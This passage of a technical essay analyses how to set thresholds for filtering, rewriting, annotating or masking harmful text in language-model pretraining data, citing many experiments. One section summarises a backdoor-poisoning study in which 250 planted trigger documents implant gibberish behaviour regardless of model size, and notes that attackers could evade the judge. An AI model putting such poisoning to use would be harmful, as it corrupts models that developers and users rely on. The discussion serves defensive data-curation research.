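The next table gives the results for each combination of filters. Target knowledge is the average accuracy on two versions of the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. General ability is the average of four standard benchmarks. The last column leaves out LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

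| Filter in main phase | Filter in late phase | Target knowledge | General ability | General ability without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% | 59.0% |
| List only | List only | 29.9% | 55.5% | 58.3% |
| List only | List and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| List and classifier | List only | 31.0% | 56.2% | 58.7% |

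Every filter removed about two-thirds of the above-chance knowledge, far more than noise could explain. The differences between the filters, however, could be noise, because their averages are only 1.1 points apart and the choice of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about one point (one version of the test has 868 questions and the other has 1,076). The differences in general ability look larger, but they come mainly from LAMBADA, where scores seem to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report 47.1% for the unfiltered model on LAMBADA in one table and 51.9% in another. Without LAMBADA, the filters are within a point of each other.

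The choice of test questions can change which filter appears to remove more knowledge. On all the WMDP biology questions, the model with the list-only filter scored lower than the model with the classifier in the late phase (39.9% against 41.2%). But other language models could answer 405 of those questions from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the list-only model scored slightly higher (34.7% against 33.9%). Choosing a threshold this way therefore depends on the quality of the test, much as the second view depends on the quality of the labels.

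### A threshold means nothing apart from its scorer

Both projects removed weapons-related text and tested their models on WMDP, but O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 and Chen and colleagues used 0.939. If the thresholds are read as probabilities, O'Brien and colleagues' implies that a missed document is 94 times as bad as a lost one. Chen and colleagues' implies that a lost document is 15 times as bad as a missed one, since 0.939/0.061 ≈ 15. It's hard to believe that anyone trying to keep weapons information out of a model thinks that.

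More likely, the two classifiers distribute their scores differently. In the late phase, the list sent 9.36% of documents to O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. The shares removed at each threshold imply that about 47% of those documents scored below 0.0105, 31% between 0.0105 and 0.5, and 22% above 0.5. Because nearly half the scores fall in the bottom hundredth of the scale, a threshold near zero is not extreme. A developer therefore can't use a paper's threshold with a different judge. The share of documents removed is easier to carry over, but only to a similar corpus.

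### Whether harm depends on the share or the number

Training experiments can also test the cost formulas' assumption that each harmful document adds the same amount of harm. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues tested this assumption on image generators in *No Safe Dose* (2026). They trained the same model on datasets that differed only in size and in how many unsafe images they contained. Each resulting model then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

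| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The first unsafe images increase unsafe output the most. Between 0% and 1.2%, each percentage point of unsafe training data adds 3.3 points of unsafe output, but between 5% and 9.6% it adds only 0.2. Friedrich and colleagues reached the two higher shares in the large sets by duplicating unsafe images, which might have made the extra ones less harmful. But the last row has no added duplicates, and its unsafe output is almost the same.

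The share of unsafe images matters more than their number. The datasets in the second and last rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, yet the model trained on the smaller dataset generates many more unsafe outputs. With the share fixed at 1.2%, using an eighth of the images made no statistically significant difference. Training for twice as long at a share of 0.6% didn't either, so the number of times the model sees unsafe images doesn't fully explain the effect.

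The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe outputs 16.6% of the time. When Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the training set using only images that four separate classifiers all judged safe, the rate fell only to 13.6%. They think the model can combine safe elements into unsafe images. No threshold would fix this, and a developer who looked only at the training data would not discover the problem.

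*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for documents that an attacker plants, finding that their number matters rather than their share. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

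Here missed documents do almost no harm until there are enough of them, and then the harm jumps. If an attacker plants 250 documents, a filter that catches 60% of them leaves 100 and prevents the attack. If the attacker plants 1,000, the filter has to catch 90% to leave the same number. A competent attacker would also write documents that the judge scores as harmless.

The two results are probably compatible. The share of examples in an unsafe style matters because they compete with all the safe examples of how to respond to similar prompts. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so extra clean text does little to dilute what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of harmful examples mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. By contrast, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace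 in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs on 50 to 200 examples and doesn't mention a trigger. In those runs, a measure of harmful training in the model's weights followed the share of harmful examples and barely changed with their number.

No one has shown either pattern for rare technical facts, which are what matter for weapons. A recipe that appears in only a few documents seems more like the trigger than like a style. If so, H would stay the same when the corpus doubles, whereas for toxic language it would roughly halve.

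### What the model loses with the benign text

The cost of lost text, B, also varies with whom the text is about, as Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison of filters shows. Besides the word list described earlier, they tested a classifier called profanity-check, which removed 0.89% of the sentences naming Western women and 0.21% of those naming Western men. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't one of the five most common in the unfiltered sample. For men, the removed occupations were much the same as those in the unfiltered text.

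These figures count everything the filters removed, whether or not by mistake, so some of the gap may reflect sentences that a developer would want to drop. But general benchmarks such as those in the table above would not detect the gap either way, because a model can lose most of what it knew about a small group of people and still get the same score on high-school physics. A developer who relies on trained models to measure B needs a test for each kind of loss they care about.

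Different filters also remove different text. The profanity-check filter flagged only 36% of the sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged. Two judges that flag the same share of a corpus can therefore differ considerably in how much their filtering harms the trained model, which is another reason to test the judge and the threshold together.

Some harmful text may even be worth keeping. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then applied several methods for making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer better responses over worse ones. The table shows toxicity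 on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts about demographic groups.

| Share of 4chan text | No treatment | Weak steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but much less toxic after treatment. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to suppress without affecting anything else. With DPO, toxicity was lowest, at 26.9, when 4chan made up 15% of the data, and rose to 29.3 at 20%. The gain was much smaller with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where toxicity fell only from 39.3 to 37.6 at 10%. They also report that 38.5% of jailbreak attacks succeeded against the steered model trained on 4chan data, compared with 46% without that data, but with 200 prompts the difference could easily be chance.

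On this evidence, H for toxic text is negative up to a share of about 10%. Mendu and colleagues' judge labelled only 4.1% of Common Crawl toxic, so a developer who planned to treat the model afterwards might do best not to filter for toxicity at all. One experiment with small models and a single forum isn't enough to justify that, but it does show that whether to filter can depend on what happens after pretraining, which a penalty assigned to each document doesn't account for.

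O'Brien and colleagues suggest why removing text worked for dangerous knowledge but not for toxicity. They think a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it, but doesn't need to know a dangerous fact to avoid stating it. A model can also pick up toxic habits from many sources, while precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents. Rathi and Radford's results fit this account. They expected that models trained without medical text might be harder to train to refuse medical questions, but those models learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one did.

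### Whether one cost per document is good enough

These results rule out a single value of H for a whole corpus, because H can fall as harmful text accumulates, jump once there is enough of it, or even be negative. But the formulas only require the harm added by one more missed document at the threshold the developer is considering. The developer can estimate this by training models on data filtered at two nearby thresholds and dividing the change in harm by the change in the number of harmful documents kept.

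The estimate holds only near those thresholds. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, each extra point of unsafe data did about 17 times as much damage at the bottom of the range as at the top. If H is 20 for a nearly clean corpus and falls in the same proportion, it is about 1.2 for a heavily contaminated one. Without rewriting, the threshold would be 4.8% in the first case and 46% in the second. The cost formulas had the same problem of multiple answers. The developer can avoid this by including at least one very strict threshold among the training runs.

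### Small models as stand-ins

The obvious objection to the third view is that training takes too much computation. Training each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs, and a leading company's model takes far more computation. Running their filter added less than 1% to the computation, so a developer could score the corpus a hundred times with the computation needed for one extra training run.

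The usual remedy is to compare thresholds on small models. Each of Li and colleagues' models needed at most 192 GPU-hours, about 1% of what each of O'Brien and colleagues' models needed. But results from small models can be misleading. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 23 versions of a corpus that differed in filtering, duplicate removal and sources. When they ranked the versions by how well a model with 125 million parameters predicted held-out text, the ranking often disagreed with the one from a billion-parameter model whose training settings they had tuned separately for each version. In one comparison of two corpora, slightly raising the small model's learning rate (the size of each training step) reversed which corpus came out better.

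They explain this by approximating the effect of a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in loss on the held-out text is roughly

change ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀCg,

where g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the held-out text and C describes the curvature of the held-out loss. The first term measures how far learning from the training data also helps with the held-out text. The second depends on curvature and grows with η², so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh a real difference in the first. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the small models with a tiny learning rate, which makes the second term negligible. With a rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.0003, the rank correlation between the small and large models rose above 0.95.

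This fix takes little compute and works for measuring B if B mostly depends on general prediction, but it may not work for H. Wang and colleagues measured loss on general text, and a tiny model trained at a very low learning rate may never learn the rare facts that the filter is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did too poorly on medical benchmarks to show whether filtering had worked. They instead used loss on medical text to compare 521-million-parameter models trained on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed.

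The right threshold may also depend on the size of the model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training computation by a factor of about 30, and removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of 7,000. Tests on a small model would therefore underestimate the benefit of a strict filter, and they may also underestimate the harm of discarding useful text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computation, it can be best not to filter web text for quality at all, because larger models can make use of text that hurts smaller ones. That result is about low-quality text, not harmful text, but larger models would presumably also get more out of the benign documents that a safety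 filter discards by mistake.

A developer could use less compute by training one model up to the late phase and then comparing several thresholds in that phase alone. In O'Brien and colleagues' setup, the late phase is one-eleventh of the tokens. This leaves the threshold for the main phase untested, but the late phase has much more scientific text and is probably where mistakes matter most.

Noise limits all of these comparisons. If Chen and colleagues' margin of ±0.4 points is typical, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.57 points. The results for two thresholds would have to differ by over 1.1 points to be distinguishable from noise. That is nearly 40% of the total effect of their filter. A few runs can show that filtering works, and perhaps that one threshold is far too lax, but they can't show which of ten thresholds is best.

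### Thresholds that suit a range of costs

If training runs can only narrow H to a range, the developer can choose thresholds that do tolerably well across that range. For example, suppose people using the six-score judge agree on the other costs (B = 1, r = 0.05, d = 0.1, ρ = 0.1) but their estimates of H run from 5 to 100. The table gives the mean cost per document for four pairs of thresholds.

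| Rewrite from score | Discard from score | H = 5 | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95 | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.393 |
| 10 | 95 | 0.057 | 0.092 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 85 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.221 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.091 | 0.109 | 0.202 |

The first pair is the best possible at H = 5, the third at H = 20 and the last at H = 100. The third pair is the best choice for any H from about 17 to 62, so two people whose estimates of H differ by a factor of three may still choose the same pair.

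For the full range, one option is to choose the pair with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the pair's cost minus the cost of the best pair for the true H. The third pair meets this criterion, with a regret of 0.023 at H = 5 and 0.018 at H = 100. The first pair's regret reaches 0.19. The developer only needs to check the two ends of the range, because the cost of a fixed pair rises in a straight line with H, while the lowest achievable cost is the minimum of several such lines and so bends downwards. The gap between them is therefore largest at one end.

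Regret depends on the unit, which here is the value of a benign document. A developer who would rather limit the percentage by which losses exceed the minimum would choose the second pair, which is at most 38% above it, compared with up to 56% for the third. Both pairs start rewriting at a score of 10 and differ only in what happens to documents scored 85, which are 2% of the corpus.

A developer willing to put probabilities on H can use its mean, because expected costs are linear in H. If 5, 20 and 100 are equally likely, the mean is about 42, which gives thresholds of 0.4% and 17% and again leads to the third pair. The high estimates dominate this mean, so a developer who sees even a small chance of a catastrophic H will end up with strict thresholds.

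This also suggests using a small training budget to compare the first and last pairs, which the people who disagree most would choose. No practical number of runs could distinguish the second pair from the third. If a model trained with the first pair shows no more harmful knowledge than one trained with the last, the high estimates of H are probably wrong.

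## Fourth view: flag widely and make the middle action cheap

In the first three views, the developer tries to set each threshold correctly. In the fourth, they design a middle action that takes so few resources and changes documents so little that the revise threshold can be very low and doesn't have to be exact. A harmless document that the judge flags by mistake then gets a light edit or a short comment and loses almost nothing.

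The formula for the revise threshold, (r + d)/((1 − ρ)H + d), supports this. Its numerator is the loss from treating a benign document, and as r and d shrink towards zero, so does the threshold. The next table shows the effect for the six-score judge, with H = 20, B = 1 and ρ = 0.1 as before. The first cost column uses r = 0.05 and d = 0.1, and the second divides both by ten. Every rule discards documents that score 85 or higher.

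| Rewrite from score | Mean cost, r + d = 0.15 | Mean cost, r + d = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.181 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.053 |
| 30 | 0.093 | 0.078 |
| 60 | 0.139 | 0.134 |

At the higher rewrite cost, setting the rewrite threshold at 0 instead of 10 doubles the mean cost. This mistake made the near-perfect correction in the first view worse than no correction. At the lower rewrite cost, a threshold of 0 is no longer a mistake, and rewriting the whole corpus without a judge would give a mean cost of only 0.063. Setting the threshold too high still raises the mean cost considerably, because a missed document does as much harm as before.

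The filter threshold hardly changes. As r and d approach zero, it rises from 29% toward B/(B + ρH), which is 33% here.

### Reflections instead of removal

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, come closest to testing this view. They scored a corpus of 500 billion tokens with a small classifier that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) released with *Safety Pretraining*. The classifier rates each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Excluding repeated copies, 4.7% of documents scored 3 or above.

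Minder and colleagues kept these documents in the corpus and had a language model add a short first-person reflection to each. For a harmful text, the model explained what was wrong and cited the relevant article from a "constitution" of 35 articles on matters such as dignity, honesty and safety. The researchers also had reflections added to an equal amount of randomly chosen benign text, so that moral reasoning would not appear only next to harmful material in the training data.

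Each reflection appears at a random point in the document, after a marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a chat. During training, the model cannot use the reflection to predict the text after it, and that text's position numbers continue as if the reflection were not there. The model therefore learns from the document almost exactly as it would without the reflection, so d is close to zero for a document the classifier flagged by mistake.

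The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text, but r is higher than that because a model also has to read each document before commenting on it. Generating the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model on the corpus. That compute doesn't grow with the size of the trained model, so for a model 100 times as large on the same text, the reflections would add only about 2% to the pretraining compute.

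### How imprecise the judge was

Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign. The classifier's typical mistakes included domain registration records, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets. Claude also lowered the scores of 85% of the sampled documents that the classifier had scored 3, which puts them below the threshold. Even if every document scored 4 belonged above the threshold, at most 38% of the flagged documents would be harmful by Claude's standard.

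A developer who discarded documents based on these scores would mostly throw away harmless text. Minder and colleagues kept the low threshold because a false positive only adds a reflection to harmless text, whereas a false negative gets no treatment.

Claude is a language model, so the 2.7% measures agreement between two models rather than the true share of severe documents. The audit covered only documents that scored 3 or above, so it can't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed, and this view depends heavily on how many it missed. If 1% of the unflagged documents were harmful, the classifier would have missed at least a third of the harmful documents in the corpus.

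### What the reflections did

To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues trained several 3-billion-parameter models on the same documents in the same order. One model had no treatment, and a "filtered" one was given the flagged documents but not trained to predict them. Others had reflections throughout training, in the final stage only, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models in the same way to be chat assistants.

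On a test that asks which of four actions fits the constitution, the model with reflections throughout scored 66.7%, against 55.2% for the untreated model. In moral dilemmas written for AI systems, it chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often. Neither filtering nor late reflections produced this improvement. Every model with reflections resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers) better than the filtered and untreated models. General ability and the rate of refusing harmless requests stayed about the same.

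A set of smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, allows a direct comparison with filtering. On the constitution test, the model with reflections throughout scored 37%, the filtered model 30% and the untreated model 26%. Guessing would score 25%. In a preliminary report on models of this size, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that filtering made models no safer against jailbreaks, and perhaps slightly less safe.

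These gains depend on what happens after pretraining. The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples also contained reflections in the same style. Removing the direction in each model's activations that controls refusals broke its resistance to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. The published error bars leave out variation between training runs.

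No run varied the threshold. The closest test, on the smaller models, limited reflections to either harmful or benign documents, and both versions did worse than the mixture. Reflections on benign text therefore seem to do some good, and a false positive may even help a little. Consistent with this, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding favourable text about AI systems to pretraining improved alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later training. If much of the benefit comes from the added text, it matters less which documents the judge picks.

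### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

Maini and colleagues also flag widely, but they mostly replace flagged text instead of commenting on it. They score each document with both an embedding-based classifier and a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and use the higher of the two scores so as to miss as little as possible. The score then decides what happens:

- Documents scored 0 go into training unchanged.
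- For scores 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites the text in one of twelve formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, and explains why the subject is sensitive.
- Documents scored 4 or 5 become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A model then turns those dialogues into educational articles with a moral lesson.

The lowest threshold flags far more documents than the threshold of 3 that Minder and colleagues used. On their corpus, a threshold of 1 would have flagged 22.6% of documents.

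To compare these actions, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them as assistants on data that included some safety examples. They then trained the models on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it. General ability is the average of nine benchmarks.

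| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All text, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Discarding everything scored above 0 made the model less safe than doing nothing, but adding rewritten versions of the milder documents made it safer. Each row of the table adds to the ones before it, so the results don't show what refusals or moral lessons would do alone. The refusal dialogues also resemble the test, so some of their effect may come from practice with the format. The test measures whether a model will comply with a harmful request, not whether it has the dangerous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out.

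The results give the fourth view some indirect support. Minder and colleagues audited a version of the same classifier, so many of the refusals and lessons here probably came from harmless pages too, though the share may differ because the corpus was different. The treatment still worked, and average ability didn't fall.

Rewriting on this scale is expensive but no longer unusual. Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, nearly 40 times the length of Minder and colleagues' reflections. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens just to compare ways of rephrasing web text for pretraining.

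### What each action leaves in the model

The middle actions differ most in what they do with harmful knowledge.

| Action | What happens to flagged text | Damage if it was benign | Harmful knowledge that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A model writes a new version | Lost or altered details | Whatever the new version keeps |
| Annotating | The text stays, with a comment | Almost none | All of it |
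| Tagging | The text stays, with a warning marker | The model treats a harmless subject as suspect | All of it |
| Masking tokens | The model doesn't learn to predict the flagged words | Loss of those words only | Little, if the classifier finds the right words |

Clarke proposes having the rewriter remove the undesirable part, while Maini and colleagues want to keep the facts and change how the text presents them. Keeping the facts makes sense for the history of a massacre, but the facts in a poison recipe are themselves harmful, so ρ would stay close to 1 however carefully the model framed them.

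Tagging has the longest history of the four. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues described conditional training, in which each piece of text carries a label based on human preferences. The model learns from both good and bad text, and the developer asks only for the good kind when using it. Maini and colleagues adapt the idea by inserting a warning marker at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. When the model writes, a search procedure checks how likely the marker is to follow each candidate continuation, drops the half where it is most likely, and picks the most fluent of the rest. After the mathematics training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when tags were used in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning.

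A false positive is worse for tagging than for annotating, because a reflection can describe a page as harmless but a tag can only mark it as unsafe. The marker works because it never appears in safe text, so a judge that tags source code and safety data sheets weakens the signal and may teach the model to steer away from that kind of text. Tagging also protects only the developer's own use of the model, since anyone who has the weights can run it without the search.

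Masking is the only one of the four designed to keep the knowledge out while leaving the rest of the document in place. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. Loss masking keeps the flagged words in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them in the context with a neutral placeholder. Both can remove as much medical ability as document filtering does while preserving more of the model's knowledge of biology.

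Removal leaves less medical knowledge in the model than loss masking or document filtering does. An attacker needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning text to bring a 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical ability back to normal after removal as after a standard unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The factor was 3 after loss masking and 1.5 after document filtering. The improved refusals that Rathi and Radford found also came from removal, while the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

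Rathi and Radford argue that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if its threshold is low enough and the trained model is large enough. A low threshold removes nearly all the medical words and most of the others, but a large model can relearn the non-medical material from what is left. They lowered the threshold of a good classifier and trained models of up to 521 million parameters, so their results are more direct evidence about wide flagging than about poor judges. Unlike the reflections, their wide flagging visibly reduced general performance.

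Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, suggests a fifth middle action, which is to train on borderline documents less often instead of removing them. Young reports no experiments, and the cost model gives a reason for doubt. If a document appears at a fraction w of its normal frequency, the expected cost is

w × pH + (1 − w) × (1 − p)B.

This is a weighted average of the harm from keeping and the harm from discarding, so it can never be lower than both. Down-weighting helps only if harm is not proportional to frequency. For example, a model might learn most of what it can from a benign page in a few exposures but need many to pick up a bad habit.

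### When the middle action does damage

A rewrite can distort the facts. One of Maini and colleagues' examples starts from the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption says two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground. The rewrite is a conversation between a parent and child about a picture of "some people hanging from trees". The caption mentions no trees, and the printed part of the conversation leaves out the city, the year and the number of victims. A model trained only on the rewrite would learn that lynchings were wrong, but would learn little about the ones in Duluth.

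General benchmarks are a weak check on such losses. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the average benchmark score rose after rewriting, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was 33.0%, compared with 35.2% for unchanged text and 34.6% for score-0 text only. These differences may be noise. A better way to measure d is to take facts from flagged documents and test whether the trained model can recall them.

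Rewriting may also create a new weakness. Maini and colleagues' model did badly against a jailbreak that presents harmful requests as educational. Minder and colleagues suspect that training on harmful material in educational form made the model more receptive to such requests. This remains a hypothesis because the models they compared differed in both training data and fine-tuning.

The judge and the rewriter can also make errors on the same documents. Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 4 to a light-hearted article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. Maini and colleagues found that Llama models overstated harm in this way and chose other models as judges, but they still used Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter. A model that flags an article about sunglasses for self-harm will probably also rewrite it badly. At a score of 4, their pipeline would replace this harmless article with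 a refusal that teaches nothing useful. If most false positives ended that way, d would be larger than B, and the formulas would rule out rewriting altogether.

The developer therefore has to measure d on benign documents that the judge flags, not on benign documents in general. A second model can limit the damage if it reads the document. In Minder and colleagues' pipeline, the model that writes the reflections can treat a harmless page as harmless, whatever the classifier's score. In a test on 5,000 documents, another language model accepted 95% of the reflections, and about 91% of those on the most harmful documents. This second language model had agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time on whether to accept a reflection.

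This approach still needs a filter threshold. When the harm lies in what a document teaches, annotating and tagging leave ρ at about 1. The condition for using a middle action then fails, however little effort the action takes, and the two-action threshold applies again. Masking can replace discarding if the dangerous part is a few sentences in a useful document, but not if the whole document is a set of instructions. Thresholds on single documents also can't catch risks that come from combining documents. Young gives the example of a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial that are each harmless but together make a dangerous synthesis possible.

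Discarding can be justified even when the judge is imprecise, if the harm is severe enough. Suppose 2.7% of the documents that Minder and colleagues' classifier scored 5 really are severe, and only those do harm. If annotation doesn't reduce that harm, discarding the whole group is right when keeping one severe document is more than 36 times as bad as losing a benign one. A developer worried about pathogen instructions could reasonably discard the whole group, but annotation would make more sense if the worst documents were merely abusive.

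## How much a judge's stated probability tells

The first and second views give no way to separate documents with the same score. If a judge gives most of the corpus one number, the pipeline has to treat all those documents alike. The third view has the same limitation, because training runs can only compare the cuts that the scores allow. The fourth view relies less on the score, but unless the developer rewrites everything, it still works only if harmful documents score above the lowest value.

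People who disagree about the four views therefore disagree partly about how finely a language model's stated probabilities divide a set of documents, which is a factual question.

### Scores that cluster on a few numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 on 42% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of them, and 79% of those answers were correct.

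The same thing happens when models classify text, which is closer to what a judge does. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a standard sentiment dataset, and that more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%.

Dai and Wang report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, which would mean that the ratings rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well. At least two of these figures look wrong. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions, so a rating of 100 gives almost no information about whether an answer is correct. Even if its other ratings had separated right from wrong answers perfectly, the accuracies in the paper would limit its average AUROC to about 0.62, but the paper reports 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the limit is about 0.69 and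 the reported figure is 0.74. The clustering is better supported, because several other studies found it too.

When a judge's scores cluster at a few values, the number of flagged documents changes in jumps as the threshold moves. If a judge uses 90, 95 and 100 but nothing in between, thresholds of 91 and 95 flag the same documents. Raising the threshold from 95 to 96 then unflags every document scored 95, which for GPT-5.2 would be 42% of its ratings. A developer who can rewrite only 15% of the corpus may find that the available thresholds flag either 3% or 40%. They could rewrite a random subset of the documents that share a score, but they couldn't use the score to choose among them.

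Two thresholds create three groups, so three distinct values are enough if they divide the documents in the right places. Suppose the six-score judge gave one number to all the documents it now scores 10, 30 or 60, and another to those it scores 85 or 95. With the costs from the worked example, the mean cost would still be 0.089, because the pipeline already rewrites everything in the middle group and discards everything in the top one.

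Having fewer values makes it harder to respond to a change in costs. With H at 100, the judge with one middle value can't single out the documents scored 60 for discarding, so the mean cost is modestly higher, at 0.221 instead of 0.202. Failing to separate documents near the bottom of the scale raises the cost more because most of the corpus is there, as with the earlier judge that answers from 0 to 9.

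### Small models, reasoning models and frontier models

The clustering is worst in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions and asked them for a confidence from 0 to 100%. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. Two models never went below 50 in more than 500 answers. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

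Cacioli points out that recalibration can't fix this, but the models seemed to have some of the missing information. Average confidence across the seven models was lower on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50 between a question's difficulty and its rating. Replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", made things worse, and five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly.

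Models trained to reason at length before answering have the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three such models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

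RLCR is a reinforcement learning method that scores stated confidence with the Brier score. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a short derivation. Reinforcement learning only adjusts what the model actually writes. If the model writes confidence value i with probability π_i, the gradient for that value is

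π_i × (expected reward for value i − average expected reward).

Training barely reinforces a value that the model writes once in 10,000 answers, however good that value would be. Instead, the model shifts weight among the few high numbers it already uses, which improves the average but not the ranking.

Their remedy is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 1 (if that answer was right) or 0 (if it was wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then balance the training set so that each target value has the same number of examples. Adding this round improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. A developer who trains a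 judge could do something similar, but for rare harm, target values near zero need more examples.

Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question three times. A quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

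Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of the scale, and its accuracy rose with its stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating that figure every time. Its confidence was clearly higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with Dai and Wang's figures for nearly the same model. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. A capable model can easily recognise a question that nobody could answer, whereas harm in a web page is seldom that obvious.

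The worst Brier score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose ratings clustered near 25 and between 80 and 100. Within each generation of every model family, the larger model had the better score. This is a problem for filtering, because a developer who has to filter hundreds of billions of tokens will want a small, cheap judge.

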